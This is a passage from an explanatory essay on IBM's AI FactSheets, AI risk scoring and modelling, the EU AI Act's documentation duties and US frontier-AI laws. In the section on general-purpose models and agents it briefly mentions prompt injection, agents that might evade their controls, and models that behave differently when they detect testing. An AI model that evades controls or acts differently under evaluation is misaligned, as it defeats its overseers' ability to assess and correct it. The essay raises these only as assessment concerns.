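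If every assessor uses equal weights, buyers can compare all the models on the market, but the best-scoring model may be a poor choice for a particular bank. Assessors can instead choose weights to suit the bank's use, which makes the score more relevant to the bank but not comparable with one calculated for a factory. A supplier who chooses the weights can also pick ones that favor its own model.

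Publishing the separate scores would solve much of this, because the bank could then apply its own weights and set minimum scores. If it needs robustness of at least 0.7, model A fails however fair it is, which the 0.84 does not show. But separate scores are comparable only if assessors use the same metrics. A factory that predicts manufacturing defects has no use for a measure of human fairness, and two lenders may have good reasons to define fairness differently. Piorkowski and colleagues leave open how to compare models when the metrics vary. The choice between one FactSheet template and many poses much the same problem, and a small common set of metrics with additions for each use would be a sensible compromise here too.

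### From scores to harm

In safety engineering, risk commonly combines the probability of harm with its severity, and none of these scores measures risk in that sense. Two lenders could use models with identical fairness scores, one for 1,000 applications a year and the other for ten million, and the second could wrongly refuse thousands of times as many people.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that scores on tests of what AI models can do are inputs to a risk model, not its output. A risk model needs a scenario that leads step by step from a source of danger to harm, plus an estimate of how likely and severe that harm is.

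Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a way to quantify AI risk and apply it to cyberattacks. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. To use invented figures, if 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed and each success does $500,000 of damage, the yearly damage is $10 million. If an AI model doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 3 percent, the damage rises by $20 million to $30 million. The real method uses ranges of estimates from experts and runs many simulations to produce a range of possible damage.

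A risk estimate in dollars per year is far more useful for deciding whether to release a model than a robustness score of 0.6, but the numbers needed to calculate it are hard to find. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts, who described patchy incident reports and sources that differed widely in their estimates of damage. The steps in a scenario may also depend on one another, and the number of pairs that might be correlated rises from ten with five parameters to 45 with ten.

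Companies can also manipulate probabilities. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, show that a system can look safe or dangerous depending on what counts as the event. A chatbot with a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm in each conversation looks safe, but ten million conversations a year would lead to about ten cases of harm. They warn of "risk hacking", in which companies pick the interpretation that suits them. A company could even collect very little data, observe no harm and report a probability of zero.

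The weighting problem also arises in ranking AI risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the severity of harm from AI risks over five years, across ten areas of harm. Ranking risks across those areas involves judgements such as how many deaths are as bad as systematic voter suppression. Few companies had quantified the risk they would tolerate in 2025. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), four of five AI developers scored zero on whether they stated that risk as a probability multiplied by a severity, and the fifth scored 50 percent.

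For the bank's credit model, the five dimensions are still the better place to start. The bank can measure fairness and accuracy directly, and it knows how many people apply, so it could turn an error rate into a rough count of people harmed. Scenario modelling suits rarer and larger dangers. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption, and Jackson and colleagues leave algorithmic bias out of their scope.

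### General-purpose models and agents

The 2022 paper is mostly about models that do one job, such as scoring loans or detecting fraud. A foundation model, a large model with many possible uses, is harder to assess in isolation. In their 2025 paper on identifying the risks of such models, Piorkowski and colleagues, with Richards as second author, argue that how a model is used should determine which risks matter. A model that sometimes invents facts may be harmless for brainstorming a story but dangerous for summarising a legal contract.

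They sketch a set of questionnaires for people to complete when they define a use, acquire a model and build it into a product. For a chatbot at a tourist attraction, the answers flag prompt injection, in which someone types text designed to make the model misbehave, because any visitor can type to the chatbot and see its reply. If the model's documentation doesn't mention whether anyone screened the training data for toxic content, the authors would flag toxicity as a risk too. This is a good rule because a supplier gains nothing by leaving that information out. But the questionnaires produce only a list of possible risks for people to review, without estimating how likely or serious each one is. The authors illustrate them with an example but don't test them on users.

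The list of risks has also grown well beyond five. Richards and 19 co-authors wrote *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), an IBM catalogue of AI risks with tools for building questionnaires. According to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), the catalogue now has a category for agents, AI systems that take actions themselves to carry out tasks.

The original dimensions still apply to agents, but they leave out much of what makes agents risky. Prompt injection is a robustness problem, for instance, and an agent that leaks customers' details has failed on privacy. But the same robustness score implies a very different level of risk for an agent that drafts emails than for one that can send payments, so an assessor has to examine the agent's tools and permissions as well as the model. None of the five dimensions covers how much a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, or whether an agent might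 evade its controls.

Agents also weaken the comparison with a home inspection. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop raised the concern that an AI model, unlike a house, may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. An assessor could then get the same reassuring score every time, which would satisfy the reliability requirement, but still learn little about how the model behaves in use.

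## FactSheets in IBM products, disclosure law and practice

IBM began turning FactSheets into software while the researchers were still trying out their method. The AI FactSheets 360 website appeared in 2020. That December, Dobrin (2020), writing for IBM, announced plans to add the automated parts of FactSheets to Watson Studio, a tool for building models within IBM's data platform, Cloud Pak for Data. Customers would get a template specifying which facts to collect, software to collect them as the model develops, and a report combining them.

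IBM's sales argument was that the software would save companies work on documentation, which made it worth buying even if no customer read the result. The 2019 paper had instead expressed the hope that buyers would use FactSheets to choose between suppliers. Dobrin's example was a telecommunications company that spends too much time documenting its own models for regulators. In a survey IBM had commissioned, 68 percent of AI professionals at larger companies believed their teams spent a medium or large amount of time on such documentation.

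### Richards, the patent and the product

Richards's clearest link to the product is a patent, which IBM applied for in November 2019 and the US patent office granted in March 2022. *Generation and management of an artificial intelligence (AI) model documentation* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2022) lists 15 inventors alphabetically, with Richards thirteenth. The software it describes reads a policy on which facts to collect, gathers those facts as people build, test and run a model, and arranges them according to a template. For an application with several models, it can combine the models' FactSheets into one. This saves work but, as with the speech translation service, the combined FactSheet doesn't show whether the whole application works.

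Other people led the product work. Dobrin credited IBM Research in general, and VentureBeat (2020) interviewed Aleksandra Mojsilović, whom it called an architect of FactSheets. Neither mentioned Richards. Piorkowski and colleagues wrote that by 2022 Michael Hind was leading the FactSheets research project, and that Richards was then studying how lasting trust in technology forms.

IBM released the product, which it spells AI Factsheets, in January 2022 as part of Watson Knowledge Catalog (IBM, 2022). It then became a service that customers could install separately, according to IBM's *AI Factsheets for Cloud Pak for Data*. From version 4.8.3, IBM also offered it within watsonx.governance, a product for overseeing a company's AI. According to IBM's *AI Factsheets*, stand-alone use lost support with version 5.3.0, so the product is now available only within watsonx.governance.

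### What the software records

A factsheet in watsonx.governance belongs to a "use case", a record of why the business wants a model and how far the work has got. IBM describes a typical sequence, in which people and software contribute different things:

| Stage | What people do | What the software records |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The model's owner describes the need and gets approval | The use case and its status |
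| Development | A data scientist builds a model and links it to the use case | The type of model, the source of the training data and the format of the inputs |
| Validation | A validator tests the model and uploads supporting files | Results for quality, fairness and drift |
| Operation | The owner updates the status, and others review progress | Deployment details, speed, number of requests and new test results |

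For a prompt template, which is a reusable instruction to a large language model, the software records the wording, the settings, and the model's name and provider.

This deals well with forgetting, one of the main problems in the 2019 trial. The software can record where the training data came from, but people have to explain why anyone thought it suitable and whom the model might harm. IBM's *Adding custom facts to a factsheet* explains that an organisation can define extra questions and reserve places for documents such as a signed approval. Developers could still write "not applicable" here, as some did under bias.

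The main readers of these factsheets are inside the organisation. IBM names validators and approvers, and according to its *Collaboration roles for governance*, anyone with at least a viewer's role in a project can see the factsheet and generate a report from it. Customers without such a role see only what someone exports and sends them, so the product is closer to the internal record in the healthcare trial than to the public label proposed in 2019.

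### The EU's version of a FactSheet

The EU's AI Act makes much of this documentation compulsory for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act calls the supplier a provider and the bank that uses the system a deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 11*, the provider must write technical documentation before selling the system and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents, which overlap heavily with the 2019 questions:

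| Subject | 2019 FactSheet | EU technical documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended and unsuitable uses | Intended purpose, and the people the system is for use on |
| Training data | Which data, with a datasheet if one exists | Datasheets on origin, selection, labelling and cleaning |
| Tests | Datasets, metrics and reasons for choosing them | The same, with all test reports signed and dated |
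| Bias | Checks on each dataset, results by group | Accuracy for particular groups, possible discriminatory effects |
| Security | How someone could attack or abuse the service | Cybersecurity measures |
| Trade-offs | People's rights against business interests | Technical choices made to comply with the Act |
| Changes | A new version for every change | Relevant changes over the system's life |
| Human control | Whether a person checks the output before anyone acts on it | An assessment of the oversight measures needed |
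| After release | Date and effect of the last update | A plan for monitoring performance in use |
| Redress | Whether people harmed can obtain it | No item |

A supplier with a thorough FactSheet would already have much of the file the EU's AI Act requires. But the overlap doesn't show that FactSheets influenced the Act, since both draw on common practice in testing and product safety. IBM sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, and the OECD's *Use cases using the IBM Factsheets* (2023) lists the project in a catalogue of tools, but neither fact shows that lawmakers copied anything. The GovAI Coalition's form for vendors, which credits IBM's project by name, is much better evidence of FactSheets' influence.

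The technical documentation is for regulators and for notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess some products before sale. The bank gets separate instructions for use, which must contain "concise, complete, correct and clear information" that deployers can understand, according to the text quoted in activeMind.legal's *Article 13*. They must cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and the circumstances in which it could cause harm. The Act thus requires a different document for each kind of reader, as Richards and his colleagues recommended, but fixes the minimum contents of both.

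The provider must also sign a declaration of conformity stating that the system meets the Act's requirements. This is a supplier's declaration like the one the 2019 paper borrowed from other industries, but the law requires it. The provider of a credit-scoring system does the assessment itself. Among the stand-alone high-risk uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently involve notified bodies, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). National regulators can demand the file later. The EU has therefore combined compulsory disclosure with self-testing, an option that the 2019 paper left out of its forecast.

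A provider that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for giving regulators false or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1 percent. For smaller companies the lower of the two figures applies.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendment, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, advises clients that the delay gives them more time but does little to reduce the work.

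However, a system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the European Union extends this exemption to later copies of the same model. A supplier could launch a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years without the required file. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

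The amendment also strengthens a duty similar to one of the 2019 suggestions, which was that a supplier who buys a model from someone else should get its FactSheet. If a company turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over technical documentation and describe the system's known limitations and ways of failing. The provider can now be fined for refusing. The duty does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that the system should not be put to high-risk use, so many providers will presumably include such a statement.

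General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have their own rules, which have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers must give technical documentation to the EU's AI Office or national regulators on request. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)* reproduces the list of what this documentation must contain, beginning with the tasks the model should perform. Developers must also give different information to businesses that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. The AI Office checks compliance and can fine developers up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

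### Three American laws

The American state laws cover far fewer companies and address a different danger. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models and places its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a report on its intended uses and their assessment of those risks. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

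New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish frameworks and to report incidents to the state within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in The Paypers, a trade publication. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

Neither law requires routine outside checks of the developer's account, but Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, does. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Illinois roughly fits the 2019 paper's forecast that third-party certification would come last, and for the highest stakes. But the pressure came from a legislature, and the audits cover how a company handles catastrophic risk. A firm that sells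 credit scores to banks falls outside all three laws unless it also develops frontier models.

### How people document AI in practice

When documentation was voluntary, developers tended to skip the awkward parts. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. The ratings of IBM's FactSheets showed a similar pattern. The cards are now several years old, so they are better evidence of what developers do without rules than of current practice.

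Large companies have recently become more secretive. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere score developers on 100 items of disclosure in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, to about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest of any company, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

IBM's score is good evidence that a large company can disclose nearly everything on such a list and stay in business. It's weaker evidence about companies whose main product is a leading model, because IBM sells many other things. Crediting FactSheets for the score would be a guess. Companies also earn points on the index for disclosing information, which doesn't establish that the information is true.

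More disclosure might not reach the people who use AI. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build products with it and 56 who work on AI policy. They found that 28 percent of users felt current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53 percent of builders and 49 percent of policymakers. While 73 percent of builders had heard of or used system cards, 29 percent of users had. Users who knew about system cards also rated them less useful.

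The survey measured what people had noticed, so it can't show how much documentation exists, though documentation is of little use to intended readers who have never heard of it. When asked whether public documentation was available for a tool they used, 97 of the 400 respondents couldn't say, and the researchers left them out of the calculation for that question. Many respondents came from a paid survey site or the researchers' own networks.

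The information people wanted depended on the task. When asked to imagine putting a low-stakes question to a chatbot, all three groups most often chose sources, a plain explanation and an indication of how confident the system was. A FactSheet can't show the system's confidence in a particular answer. In a health scenario, the share of users who wanted to know the tool's limits rose from 12 to 44 percent. FactSheets cover limits, but a patient needs to see them on the screen while using the tool.

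The survey asked builders to imagine choosing between AI models, which is close to the situation FactSheets were designed for. The share who put at least one item such as training data, audits or documentation among their top three rose from 56 to 77 percent. This modestly supports the 2019 paper's assumption that buyers want such information, though nobody surveyed was spending real money.

Smith and colleagues conclude that no single standard can serve everyone, as Piorkowski, Richards and Hind (2022) had already argued. But the three groups surveyed agreed on much, including the importance of accuracy and privacy, which again supports a common core with additions.

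### Missing tests and lost history

The 2019 group's main safeguard against suppliers hiding bad results was automatic recording. IBM's software only partly provides this, because it starts collecting facts once someone starts tracking a model. A team could test a model elsewhere, dislike the result, change the test and only then turn tracking on. The factsheet would accurately report what was tracked but omit the earlier result.

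EU law is stronger here because it requires the technical documentation to include "all test reports", signed by the people responsible, so leaving one out breaks the law. A regulator still has to discover that the missing test took place, most likely from an employee who knows about it. SB 53's whistleblower protections help, but only at frontier developers and only for catastrophic risks. An auditor who can question staff, search their computers and rerun tests is more likely to find the omission than one who only reads the file.

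Software has a clear advantage over a PDF in keeping information current, because the factsheet updates whenever someone evaluates a tracked model. But an update can erase earlier results. IBM explained in documentation from early 2025 that a factsheet keeps only the most recent activity in each category, with each new evaluation "over-writing the previous data". If a credit model scored 0.72 for fairness before release and 0.85 in production, someone who later asked why the bank approved it at 0.72 would find only the 0.85, unless a colleague had saved a report before the production evaluation.

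This is the opposite of the 2019 rule against removing results. One of the patent's claims includes that rule, with software that adds to a factsheet "without removing previous information" and creates a new version whenever the model changes. A current record is convenient for the people running a model, but anyone investigating a past decision needs the old records too. The EU's requirement to describe changes over the system's life partly addresses this problem, and its requirement to provide every test report helps more.

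### Secrets and readers without power

Trade secrecy limits how much a public document can contain. IBM wrote when it announced the FactSheets website that a FactSheet is not meant to "disclose proprietary information about an algorithm", and "Proprietary" was an acceptable answer in the 2019 paper. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a fraud detector is less useful once fraudsters know how it works. But a supplier can use the same answer to hide the fact that nobody tested a model properly.

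The best reply to trade-secret concerns is to disclose different amounts to different readers. Under the AI Act, a provider can't withhold required documentation from a regulator by calling it secret, but the regulator must keep it confidential. California lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe the kind of information they removed, explain why, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A FactSheet could easily adopt that rule, so that anything withheld as proprietary would come with a reason that somebody with authority could check.

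A person refused a loan is in the weakest position, with no role in the bank's software, no right to the EU technical file and no contract with the company that made the model. A clearer FactSheet wouldn't change this. The group's 2021 advice to consult the people a model affects might improve the questions, but developers could ignore what those people say.

The law can help loan applicants even if they never read any documentation. Under the AI Act, they can complain to a regulator and ask the bank to explain the system's role in the decision. Public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the technical documentation through the regulator when they need it for their work, and the European Union's amendment requires the regulator to request it from the provider where necessary and "without undue delay". An equality body could then compare approval rates for different groups across thousands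 of applications, which no single applicant could do. But it needs the documentation for this, and makers of credit-scoring systems don't have to write any before December 2027.
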